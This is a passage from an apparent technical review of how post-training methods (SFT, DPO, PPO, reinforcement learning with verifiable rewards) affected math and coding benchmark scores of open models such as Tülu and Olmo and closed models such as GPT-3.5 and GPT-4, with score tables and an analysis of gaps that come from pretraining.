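| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 95.4 | 66.6 | 95.9 | 38.5 |
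| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 91.7 | 68.8 | 97.0 | 65.0 |

The largest model matched the version of GPT-4o available at the time in math and code, but not in chat. The 70B model also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini and came close to Claude 3.5 Haiku on the average of all the developers' tests, which included knowledge and safety.

At 8B and 70B, DPO raised math scores much more than the last training stage, which used verifiable rewards. At 8B, DPO added 8.1 points on GSM8K and 10.5 on MATH, while the last stage added 3.3 and 1.7. At 70B, the last stage added nothing on GSM8K and 0.7 points on MATH. At 405B, however, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and the last stage raised it by 7.4.

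DPO's contribution is surprising because no program had checked these pairs. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. This is essentially the UltraFeedback procedure, which had given Tülu 2 an average gain of less than a point on GSM8K. The new dataset was several times larger and took some of its prompts from an SFT mixture that included math. It also contained answers by the Tülu 3 SFT model, so DPO could correct some of that model's mistakes. The developers found that more unique prompts and the model's own answers both improved the overall average. However, adding pairs built from synthetic math prompts did not improve math, so more math prompts alone can't explain the gain.

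The choice of judge mattered little. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, GSM8K scores ranged only from 74.8 to 75.5 across five judges, which included Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

DPO's math gain looks much less general on tests that the developers had set aside until the end. On DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated problems, the 8B model scored 32.3 after SFT, 33.0 after DPO and 35.4 after the last stage. The 70B model stayed between 49.4 and 49.8 throughout. Leaving the math data out of the 8B model's SFT lowered its score by 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics, so what SFT taught did carry over to the held-out test. The developers suspect a formatting problem. Their models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, which MATH requires, and kept doing so where it disrupted the reasoning and the automatic grading.

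HumanEval scores changed little, as one would expect since training didn't reward correct code. On an unseen test of 148 hard BigCodeBench tasks, the 8B model got worse, solving 17 tasks after SFT, 14 after DPO and 11 at the end of training. The 70B model improved overall, solving 18, 34 and 32 at the same stages.

Some 8B runs trained with verifiable rewards reached 89.4 percent on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. Greater drift from the starting model usually lowered the overall average. The developers chose the final 8B checkpoint partly by its MATH score, which may slightly inflate that score.

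### Olmo 3 and longer reasoning

The Allen Institute for AI used the same three stages for its Olmo models and also released their pretraining data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that verifiable rewards consistently improved results across model sizes. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give scores after each stage for models that reason at length before answering. They dropped older tests that no longer distinguished between models. OMEGA is a newer math test, and the HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench scores are pass@1.

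| Olmo 3 Think | MATH | AIME 2025 | OMEGA | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 94.4 | 57.6 | 37.8 | 88.2 | 67.8 | 43.9 |
| 7B, DPO | 92.4 | 62.7 | 40.5 | 91.4 | 75.1 | 50.6 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 95.1 | 64.6 | 45.0 | 89.9 | 75.2 | 52.1 |
| 32B, SFT | 95.6 | 66.2 | 43.1 | 90.0 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| 32B, DPO | 95.9 | 70.7 | 45.2 | 91.6 | 81.9 | 78.6 |
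| 32B, reinforcement learning | 96.1 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 91.4 | 83.5 | 74.2 |
| 32B, longer reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 78.1 | 53.4 | 91.5 | 83.3 | 69.1 |

The 7B model scored 94.4 on MATH after SFT alone, more than twice the final score of Tülu 3 8B. Its SFT data had about 2.3 million examples, most of which contained long worked reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Later training stages had almost no room to raise its MATH score.

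DPO again produced much of the improvement on harder tests, adding about 5 points on AIME 2025 at both sizes, and 7.3 and 6.1 points on LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning then added only 0.1 and 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench, although it now also rewarded code for passing unit tests. On OMEGA it added 4.5 and 5.4 points, about twice as much as DPO. Extending the 32B run from 750 to 2,300 steps raised its AIME 2025 score by another 5.6 points. Most of these gains are well above the variation between repeated runs, which Ettinger and colleagues put at about half a point or less on most of the math and coding tests. AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact sizes of the AIME gains are uncertain.

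The preference pairs were even simpler than Tülu 3's. For each of 200,000 prompts, the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge or any check of the answers. The larger model is so much stronger that its answer is nearly always better. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made the Olmo model worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between the paired answers, not from copying the better ones.

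The 32B model's AlpacaEval 2 score, a measure of chat quality, rose by 9.5 points with DPO but lost all of that gain during the longer reinforcement learning, even though a judge still scored some chat answers. When PPO ran too long on chat rewards, math performance fell instead.

Ettinger and colleagues also changed GRPO. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With the division, a wrong answer has an advantage of −7.9 when the other 63 answers in a group of 64 are correct, compared with −1 when half are correct. They also removed the drift penalty and discarded groups in which every answer had the same reward.

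### Algorithm or signal?

The choice of algorithm affects results even when the training signal is the same. Adding only the likelihood term raised Llama 2's first-round GSM8K score from 61.8 to 73.1 on identical pairs. In DeepSeek's tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions worked clearly better when the model kept writing new ones during training than when they all came from the SFT model, though the advantage appeared only later in training. GRPO, which also penalizes wrong solutions, did better still, and scoring each step worked better than scoring only the result.

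With chat preferences, though, changing the algorithm made little difference. In *Tulu 3*'s tests on UltraFeedback, an early SFT model averaged 55.7 over all skills. The average was 55.2 after DPO and 55.5 after the better of two PPO runs. Changing the settings of a DPO variant that corrects for answer length had a much larger effect, with averages ranging from 46.8 to 57.3. In a later comparison on a better preference mixture, PPO matched DPO or scored slightly lower, although PPO took 28 hours on two machines and DPO took four hours on one.

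The most direct evidence about the reward signal comes from *Tulu 3*, which ran PPO on GSM8K problems. It rewarded some models only for correct answers and others for correct answers plus a reward model's score. Rewarding only correct answers gave better GSM8K results, and adding the score made overall performance more erratic. Xu and colleagues' large PPO gains in programming also came from rewards based on unit tests.

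The chat-based tuning of 2023 was therefore limited mostly by its training signal, including the small number of math and coding problems in its prompts. DPO could raise math and coding scores considerably when the preferred answers were reliably sounder than the rejected ones. Checking answers with a program is one way to ensure this, but Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 show that using a strong judge or pairing answers from two models of very different ability can also work.

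## What did post-training do to these skills in closed models?

Companies have offered earlier checkpoints of a few closed models or published scores from before and after post-training. The results suggest that post-training left GPT-4's exam scores unchanged on average and that GPT-3.5 models became much better at writing a correct program on the first attempt.

### GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams

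OpenAI gave the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam skills come mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not change them significantly.

Individual scores changed much more than the average, rising on 13 exams and falling on 15. The table shows the six math exams, with scores in percent. The SAT and GRE are American admission tests, AP exams cover college-level courses taught in high school, and the AMC exams are high-school math competitions. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's percentages and question counts.

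| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4 | 86.2 | −3 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 | +4 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7 | 57.8 | −4 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 60.0 | 62.5 | +1 |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 28.0 | 24.0 | −1 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +3 |

The changes cancel exactly, so both models answered 142 of the 233 questions correctly. The five-point drop on SAT Math is only three questions and the ten-point gain on GRE Quantitative is only four, so neither is good evidence of a real change. If 40 answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and the overall tie would still be consistent with a true gain or loss of five points.

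Missing diagrams probably affected the GRE score more than RLHF did. The RLHF model's 67.5 percent matches the score OpenAI lists for GPT-4 without image input. With images, GPT-4 scored 82.5 percent.

Both models wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, so the exams did require some reasoning, but OpenAI graded only the letter. Guessing gives about 20 percent on the AMC exams, which have five options per question, and the base model scored 20 percent on AMC 12. A model that can't derive the answer can also use the options to solve an equation by trying each one, or to notice a mistake when its result isn't listed. It can't do either when a user asks for a full solution.

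OpenAI did not compare the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on free-response questions, because its way of collecting those answers probably favors a model trained to follow instructions. It published scores on LeetCode and Codeforces programming problems only for the RLHF model, and GSM8K and HumanEval scores only for the base model. The exam comparison therefore can't show whether RLHF changed GPT-4's ability to write sound solutions or working programs.

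On a sample of MMLU questions, the probabilities that the base GPT-4 model gave to the answer options closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was much worse after post-training with RLHF. Post-training can change these probabilities without changing accuracy, which matters on coding tests that allow many attempts.

### Anthropic's test on programming

Anthropic tested the effect of RLHF on code directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It took models of up to 52 billion parameters that it had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub, then trained them with RLHF on human judgments of ordinary conversations. It used no separate SFT stage with example answers, so this test isolates preference tuning better than OpenAI's. The preference data contained almost no code, because Anthropic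 had not asked the people judging the conversations to test programming.

RLHF lowered HumanEval pass@1 in the small models and raised it modestly in the large ones. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern on general language tests. They note that the human judgments came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so they may have suited large models better. They left the 3-billion-parameter model out of the coding test because its training was unstable.

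RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, which could hurt its performance when it gets many attempts at a problem. Bai and colleagues therefore tried ten combinations of sampling settings on the largest model and kept the best result for each number of attempts, $k$. The RLHF version beat its starting model at every $k$ from 1 to 100.

Prompting the starting model with a few sample conversations, including a couple with code, raised its score even more than RLHF did at many values of $k$. Bai and colleagues think RLHF helped by improving the model's general ability to follow instructions, and the prompt may have done the same without any training. RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt contained faulty code.

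The result fits the later open experiments. Anthropic released data from this project as HH-RLHF, and training Tülu 2 13B on it with either PPO or DPO changed its coding score by at most one point.

### The GPT-3.5 line

Zheng and colleagues tested several GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI once offered side by side, under the same settings and arranged them by training stage. In their account, code-davinci-002 is a base model pretrained on text and code, text-davinci-002 adds SFT, text-davinci-003 adds PPO, and gpt-3.5-turbo is a version optimized for chat. Scores are in percent.

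| Test | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 (SFT) | text-davinci-003 (PPO) | gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, worked examples | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K, answer-only examples | 18.3 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 39.1 |
| MATH | 10.2 | 8.5 | 15.6 | 33.4 |
| BBH | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
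| HumanEval, pass@100 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 78.7 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 82.3 |

On GSM8K, the SFT model solved about 170 fewer problems than the base model, while the PPO model solved nearly as many as the base model. In Tülu 2, by contrast, most of the gain came from SFT, but the SFT data included GSM8K's training problems. OpenAI's SFT data for text-davinci-002 consisted of answers written by people and model answers that people had rated 7 out of 7, so human judgments had already influenced the model before PPO.

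The recovery on GSM8K appeared only when the examples in the prompt included worked solutions. The PPO model then scored 12.1 points above the SFT model, compared with 0.4 points when the examples gave only answers. PPO seems to have improved the model's written solutions, or how well it followed the worked examples, but not its ability to answer directly. Ivison and colleagues similarly found that their PPO models wrote out steps more often.

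The MATH scores are harder to interpret. Meta reported 13.5 percent for the Llama 2 70B base model, but Zheng and colleagues got 3.7 percent and attribute the gap to the model's sensitivity to prompts. The code-davinci-002 score may be too low for the same reason, which would exaggerate the later gains.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF help weak base models more than strong ones, which gain little or even get worse (an "alignment tax"). Their evidence comes mostly from skills other than reasoning, math and coding. SFT raised the older GPT-3 from 34.3 to 46.7 on the knowledge test MMLU, but only from 12.1 to 15.6 on GSM8K and from 0.0 to 0.6 on HumanEval.

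### Why pass@1 can rise without pass@100

HumanEval pass@1 more than doubled from the base model to the PPO model, while pass@100 fell slightly. This can happen when training makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. For example, if each attempt at a problem has a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds 99.4 percent of the time. If training raises that chance to 60 percent, the first attempt becomes twelve times as likely to succeed, but pass@100 can rise by less than one percentage point.

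The base model solved 150 of the 164 problems within 100 attempts, so Zheng and colleagues describe SFT and RLHF as turning the ability to solve a problem within 100 attempts (pass@100) into the ability to solve it in one (pass@1). DeepSeek saw a similar pattern when it trained its math model with GRPO.

Random sampling lowers the base model's GSM8K score much more than the PPO model's. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, the base and PPO models score 60.2 and 59.4. At a temperature of 1.0, they score 31.2 and 57.2. The PPO model gives more of its probability to good solutions, so random choices disrupt it less. In code, sampling does not explain the whole difference. At a temperature of zero, pass@1 on HumanEval is 30.3 for the base model and 60.1 for the PPO model.

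Zheng and colleagues interpret the drop in pass@100 as an alignment tax, but the drop is only three problems and depends on the temperature. The scores in the table are for a temperature of 0.8, and at 1.0 the PPO model leads 92.7 to 86.8. When each model uses its best temperature, as in Anthropic's test, the PPO model leads 92.7 to 91.5, a difference of two problems.

A flat pass@100 also doesn't prove that training taught the model nothing new. The base model left only 14 problems unsolved, too few to reveal much new skill. HumanEval's tests are weak enough for some wrong programs to pass, and 100 attempts give a model many chances to produce one. The gain in pass@1 is valuable to users either way, because someone without tests can't tell which of 100 programs is correct.

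### Why PPO can't take all the credit

OpenAI did not disclose the data or all the training steps between these models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of PPO. It also warned that models trained with the same method might have used different data. The PPO model could have had more programming prompts, better SFT data or a different starting checkpoint.

The size of the coding gain is another reason for doubt. HumanEval pass@10 rose by 9.4 points from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. PPO on chat preferences raised a similar pass@10 average by 1.3 points in the controlled experiments on Tülu 2 13B. OpenAI's larger gain may therefore have required training on programming tasks, though the models also differ in many other ways.

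The origin of gpt-3.5-turbo is even less clear. Zheng and colleagues describe it as built on text-davinci-003 but elsewhere count it among the "smaller models", and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make a model smaller. On GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 points higher than text-davinci-003, but on HumanEval at pass@100 it scored 10.9 points lower. A different underlying model could explain both differences.

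### Tradeoffs between later versions

OpenAI kept updating both assistants after March 2023, and some updates improved one skill while weakening another. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' scores in percent; those for the two coding tests are pass@1.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 78.2 | 33.4 | 63.8 | 53.9 | 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | 76.3 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
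| GPT-3.5-turbo, November 2023 | 73.8 | 20.9 | 35.2 | 61.4 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 92.1 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 66.3 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 92.1 | 35.7 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 89.8 | 25.3 | 79.8 | 84.6 | 86.3 |

From March to June, GPT-3.5-turbo gained 26.1 points on HumanEval and lost 13.0 on MATH. The text of the paper gives a larger MATH drop, from 32.0 to 15.0. Either way, the changes are too large to be chance. Part of the MATH loss could still come from formatting, since MATH requires boxed answers. GSM8K doesn't require them, and the model's score there fell by only 1.9 points.

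*Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned the June versions of both models to recognize when a request needs an external tool and to write the call in a structured format. This training alone probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's coding gain, because GPT-4 received it too and its HumanEval score barely changed.

The June GPT-3.5 also scored 98.0 on MBPP, 12 points above GPT-4, and the November version fell back to 78.5. Training on very similar exercises could produce such a peak, but outsiders can't check this without the training data.

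GPT-4 showed a similar tradeoff later in the year. From June to November, its HumanEval score rose by 18.2 points while its MATH score fell by 10.4. The September version on OpenAI's website had already reached 84.8 on HumanEval, but it scored 79.8 on GSM8K without examples, compared with 83.9 for the June version.

Another reported loss is mostly an error. Zheng and colleagues write that GPT-4's score on MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into ten languages, fell from 82.2 in March to 68.7 in June. But their own March scores for the ten languages average 72.6, so the drop was about four points. Most of it came from Bengali, where the score fell from 66.4 to 34.4.

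An update can also lower math scores by changing whether a model writes out its steps. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 skipped the steps, and its average answer length dropped from 638 characters to 4. It called almost every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the numbers were prime.

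The same pattern appeared with happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1, as with 13, which becomes 10 and then 1. When asked how many happy numbers a short interval contained, GPT-4 was right 83.6 percent of the time in March and 35.2 percent in June, again because it stopped writing out the steps.

Both versions of GPT-4 scored 92.1 on GSM8K when Zheng and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, so these drops don't show that the model lost its mathematical skill. But the June version could be much less accurate when a user simply asked a question.

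Random variation can't explain the changes either. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one version's answers disagreed with each other 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time in the 2023 study. But 67.6 percent of GPT-4's final answers about happy numbers changed between March and June.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found more formatting mistakes in code from both June models. This is consistent with GPT-3.5's higher HumanEval score, because extra text can stop a correct program from running, and testers differ in how they extract the code.

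In July 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that a new model version could do worse on some tasks even when most of its measurements improved, so it let developers keep using a dated version. Undated model names still make scores hard to compare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed, though the study did not cover math or code.

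## How much of the gap came from pretraining?

OpenAI reported GSM8K and HumanEval scores for the GPT-4 base model. Zheng and colleagues also tested code-davinci-002, which they identify as the base model of the GPT-3.5 line, under the same settings as Llama 2 70B. With these scores, the final gap between a closed assistant and an open one can be split into two parts:

$$C_1 - O_1 = (C_0 - O_0) + \big[(C_1 - C_0) - (O_1 - O_0)\big]$$

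$C_0$ and $C_1$ are the closed model's scores before and after post-training, and $O_0$ and $O_1$ are the open model's. The first part is the gap between the base models. The second part is how much more the closed model gained from post-training, which is negative if the open model gained more.

The table gives scores in percent. The open model is Llama 2 70B before post-training and Tülu 2+DPO 70B after it. "GPT-3.5" is the March 2023 version.

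| Comparison | Closed model | Open model | Base gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 92.0 → 95.0 | 56.8 → 71.5 | 35.2 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 60.2 → 76.0 | 56.4 → 71.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5, BBH | 71.6 → 66.1 | 65.0 → 66.0 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval pass@10 | 68.9 → 88.4 | 60.1 → 68.9 | 8.8 | 19.5 |

All the final scores come from the 2023 evaluation by Ivison and colleagues, but most of the base scores come from other teams, who used different prompts, so a difference of a few points means little.

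### Against GPT-4

Before post-training, Llama 2 70B scored 35.2 points below GPT-4 on GSM8K. Open post-training added 14.7 points and OpenAI's added 3.0, which left a gap of 23.5 points. The gap therefore existed between the base models, and post-training narrowed it by 11.7 points.

The narrowing overstates how much Llama 2 caught up, because GPT-4 had only eight points left to gain. Post-training removed about three eighths of GPT-4's errors and about a third of Llama 2's. GPT-4's odds of solving a problem (the chance of solving it divided by the chance of failing) were 8.7 times Llama 2's before post-training and 7.6 times afterwards, so the gap hardly changed on that scale.

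GPT-4's three-point gain may not be real either, since Zheng and colleagues measured the finished assistant at 92.1, almost exactly the base model's score. The split between pretraining and post-training also depends on when each model was trained on GSM8K training problems. GPT-4's pretraining included them, whereas Tülu 2 was trained on them during SFT, so their effect counts toward GPT-4's base score but toward Tülu 2's post-training gain.

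On HumanEval, the base models scored 67.0 and 29.9 at pass@1, a gap of 37.1 points. The final gap of 18.1 points in the Tülu 2 evaluation isn't directly comparable, because that evaluation allows ten attempts. Meta's own assistant, Llama 2 70B Chat, allows a rough comparison, since it scored 32.3 at pass@1. Published pass@1 scores for the GPT-4 assistants of early and mid-2023 range from about 66 to 88, which puts the final gap between 34 and 56 points. Even at the upper end, post-training could have added only about 19 points, half the base gap.

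OpenAI's forecasts also suggest that GPT-4's coding skill depended heavily on the scale of its training. Before training finished, OpenAI predicted the model's results on HumanEval from smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. For a set of problems $P$ and an amount of compute $C$, it fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. As an invented example, suppose $k$ is 0.1 and the left side is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14 percent. A thousand times as much compute would halve the left side to 1, for a typical pass rate of 37 percent. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

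Llama 2 also had room to improve with more pretraining. Meta pretrained it on two trillion tokens, and *Llama 2* reports that the models showed no sign of saturation by the end. The largest Llama 2 model averaged 37.5 percent on HumanEval and MBPP, compared with 30.7 percent for the largest Llama 1 model, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On GSM8K and MATH, it averaged 35.2 percent, compared with 30.8 percent.

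### Against GPT-3.5

The two base models were close on GSM8K, at 60.2 and 56.4, and both model lines then gained about 15 points. The final gap of 4.5 points is about the size of its standard error, so it is too small to split meaningfully between pretraining and post-training. Meta had also concluded that Llama 2 70B was close to GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, but it used OpenAI's figure of 57.1 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's table does not label as a base score.

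On BBH, the open model caught up with GPT-3.5 mainly because GPT-3.5's score fell by 5.5 points from base model to assistant. The open model's score rose by 1.0 point.

In coding, most of the closed models' improvement came after the base model. Under Zheng and colleagues' settings, code-davinci-002 scored 24.2 on HumanEval at pass@1 and Llama 2 70B scored 12.7. The March assistant scored 53.9, almost 30 points above code-davinci-002. In the companies' figures, Llama 2 70B Chat gained only 2.4 points over its base model. The 11.5-point gap between the base models was therefore the smaller part of the deficit that users saw on first attempts.

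The pass@10 figures in the table support the same conclusion but are less reliable. Tülu 2+DPO 70B scored 68.9 after tuning, the same as the closed base model. However, Zheng and colleagues measured the March assistant at 72.2 instead of 88.4, which would shrink the final gap to 3.3 points.

On MATH, as in coding, most of the gap appeared after the base models were trained. Meta's figure for the Llama 2 70B base model is 13.5 percent, slightly above code-davinci-002's 10.2, while Zheng and colleagues' lower figure puts Llama 2 6.5 points behind code-davinci-002. The March version of GPT-3.5 scored 33.4 percent, about 21 points more than Llama 2 70B Chat.

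If the chat version was built on a smaller base model than code-davinci-002, some of GPT-3.5's apparent post-training gain came from different pretraining.

How much of the gap came from pretraining therefore depends on the skill and the closed model. Pretraining accounts for the GSM8K gap with GPT-4 and most of the HumanEval gap. Later training accounts for most of GPT-3.5's lead in first-attempt coding and in competition math. A single percentage would be misleading because the base gap is 1.5 times the final gap for GPT-4 on GSM8K and 66 times the final gap for GPT-3.5 on BBH.

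### The same training on different base models

The split is only arithmetic, because the gain from post-training can depend on the base model. Only OpenAI could run the ideal experiment, which would apply its post-training to Llama 2 and an open recipe to the GPT-4 base model. Researchers have instead applied one open recipe to several open base models.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers. Their general dataset combined about 50,000 shared conversations with some 37,000 other answers. People judged about 70 percent of the resulting models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy did not improve over the base model on any of the three benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, which tests factual recall. HumanEval scores did not rise even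 though about 16 percent of the data involved coding. More training data did not help, while larger base models did steadily better.

The fine-tuned models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained model did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list 83 percent of the time.

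Training on a narrow task worked much better than general imitation. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model scored 20 percent on Natural Questions. It scored 15 percent after general imitation and 27 percent after training on about 6,000 synthetic questions of the same type, compared with 31 percent for ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that open developers should focus on improving base models, because matching ChatGPT broadly through imitation would take an enormous dataset.

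Their study is weaker evidence about math and preference tuning. They used only SFT, did not test GSM8K or MATH, and noted that RLHF might improve the results. Later results show that general chat data can help with math. When Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on ShareGPT conversations alone, it scored 20.0 on GSM8K, up from 12.0 for the base model. It scored 34.0 when they trained it on their full mixture, which included worked solutions.

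In a cleaner test from 2024, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on the same Tülu 2 SFT data. Llama 3 8B, the newer model, did much better on the technical tests despite being smaller.

| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 37.0 | 30.7 | – |
| Llama 2 13B, Tülu 2 SFT | 47.8 | 45.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Tülu 2 SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 | 42.6 |

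Changing the base model added 10.8 points in reasoning, the same amount SFT had added to Llama 2. It added 11.3 points in coding, compared with 14.4 from SFT. Instruction following did not improve. A better base model therefore improved the skills in which open models trailed and left chat about the same.

Preference tuning did not make up the difference. The best PPO results on Llama 2 13B with general or mixed prompts were 53.9 in reasoning and 48.4 in coding, both well below Llama 3 8B's scores after SFT alone.

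Part of Llama 3's advantage may come from familiarity with the benchmarks. Its base model led Llama 2 13B by 26.6 points on GSM8K but by only 20.2 on the newly written GSM1k problems, so about a quarter of the lead was specific to the older test.

Comparing Tülu 2 with Code Tülu 2 isolates the effect of more pretraining on code, because both used the same SFT data but Code Tülu 2 started from Code Llama instead of Llama 2. At 7 billion parameters, HumanEval pass@10 was 36.9 for Tülu 2 and 68.9 for Code Tülu 2. The extra pretraining added 32 points, while SFT on ordinary Llama 2 added 10.1 and DPO added 3.1. Code Tülu 2 was worse at chat, scoring 58.0 on AlpacaEval compared with 73.9 for Tülu 2.

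Much of the larger Code Tülu 2 model's skill may also have been present before SFT. It scored 82.5 at pass@10, and the EvalPlus researchers had measured the same-sized Code Llama base model at 82.4, though with different prompts and sampling settings. Weak coding therefore came from the Llama 2 base models, and Meta could largely fix it by training on more code, without any preference data.

### How far the same base model could go

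The opposing argument is that general chat recipes left much of Llama 2's mathematical ability unused. If so, a low score after ordinary post-training is weak evidence of what the base model could have learned to do.

Results from specialized fine-tuning support this view. Xwin-Math 13B, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for mathematics, beat the Llama 2 70B base model on both GSM8K and GSM1k. It scored 59.6 percent on GSM1k, compared with 24.6 percent for its own base model. GSM1k's questions are new, so memorized answers can't explain the gain.

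Repeated preference tuning on checked solutions also brought Llama 2 70B Chat level with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, so closing that gap did not require a better base model.

Tülu 2 13B could already write many correct solutions that it did not usually produce first. Choosing the best of 16 answers with a 70B reward model, which had raised its GSM8K score by more than 20 points, also helped with code. Ivison and colleagues found that this method raised the share of HumanEval+ problems solved with a single submitted program from 19.3 to 37.2 percent, but raised the share on the easier MBPP+ only from 38.1 to 41.4 percent.

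This argument is weaker for competition math. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 20.8 percent on MATH after the same repeated tuning, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which had extensive math pretraining, scored 46.8 percent after SFT alone. The models' post-training also differed, but a model one tenth the size is unlikely to have done so much better without the additional pretraining.

Fine-tuning could therefore recover a lot of grade-school math ability from Llama 2, but there is much less evidence that it could have done the same for competition math.

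### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't. Yue and colleagues argued that it mostly makes the model more likely to produce correct solutions that the base model could already find. Their evidence was that scores rise at pass@1 but not at pass@k when $k$ is large enough. If they are right, the base model limits what this kind of post-training can achieve.

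The question remains open. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) cites another study that found the same amplification of existing behavior, but it also cites synthetic experiments in which models learned to combine skills in ways they had not seen.

Their own experiments give a more detailed picture. They sort test problems into those a model solves on its first attempt, those it solves only within several attempts, and those it never solves in that number. Training changes first-attempt accuracy by

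$$p_S\kappa_S + p_U\kappa_U - p_G\rho_G$$

Here $p_G$, $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the shares of the first, second and third groups. Training corrects a fraction $\kappa_S$ of the second group and $\kappa_U$ of the third, and breaks a fraction $\rho_G$ of the first. Suppose the shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent. If training corrects half of the second group and a tenth of the third, and breaks 4 percent of the first, accuracy rises by 15 + 2 − 2 = 15 points.

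The researchers fine-tuned each of three assistants on its own correct answers to logic questions that it had failed on the first attempt but solved within eight more. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 50.3 to 62.6 percent on one test and from 55.4 to 70.7 percent on another. Qwen2.5 7B improved by only 0.3 points on each, because extra attempts solved only about another 2 percent of the test problems. Training a model on correct answers to problems it had failed on every attempt lowered its accuracy.

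These results fit the view that post-training works best on skills a model already partly has. But the tuned models also solved some test problems that they had missed in every earlier attempt, so post-training isn't strictly limited to those skills. Because the study fine-tuned finished assistants on logic questions, it provides indirect evidence about reinforcement learning on math.

### Rare solutions in the pretraining data

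A large gain from reinforcement learning can also depend on something the model learned in pretraining. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the simple task of deciding whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training examples show every intermediate step, and others show only the answer. Models learn the stepwise method easily, but learning to give the answer directly is extremely hard.

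When a quarter of the examples showed the steps, the model learned to write them a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. If $p$ is the share of stepwise examples, its accuracy with random sampling is

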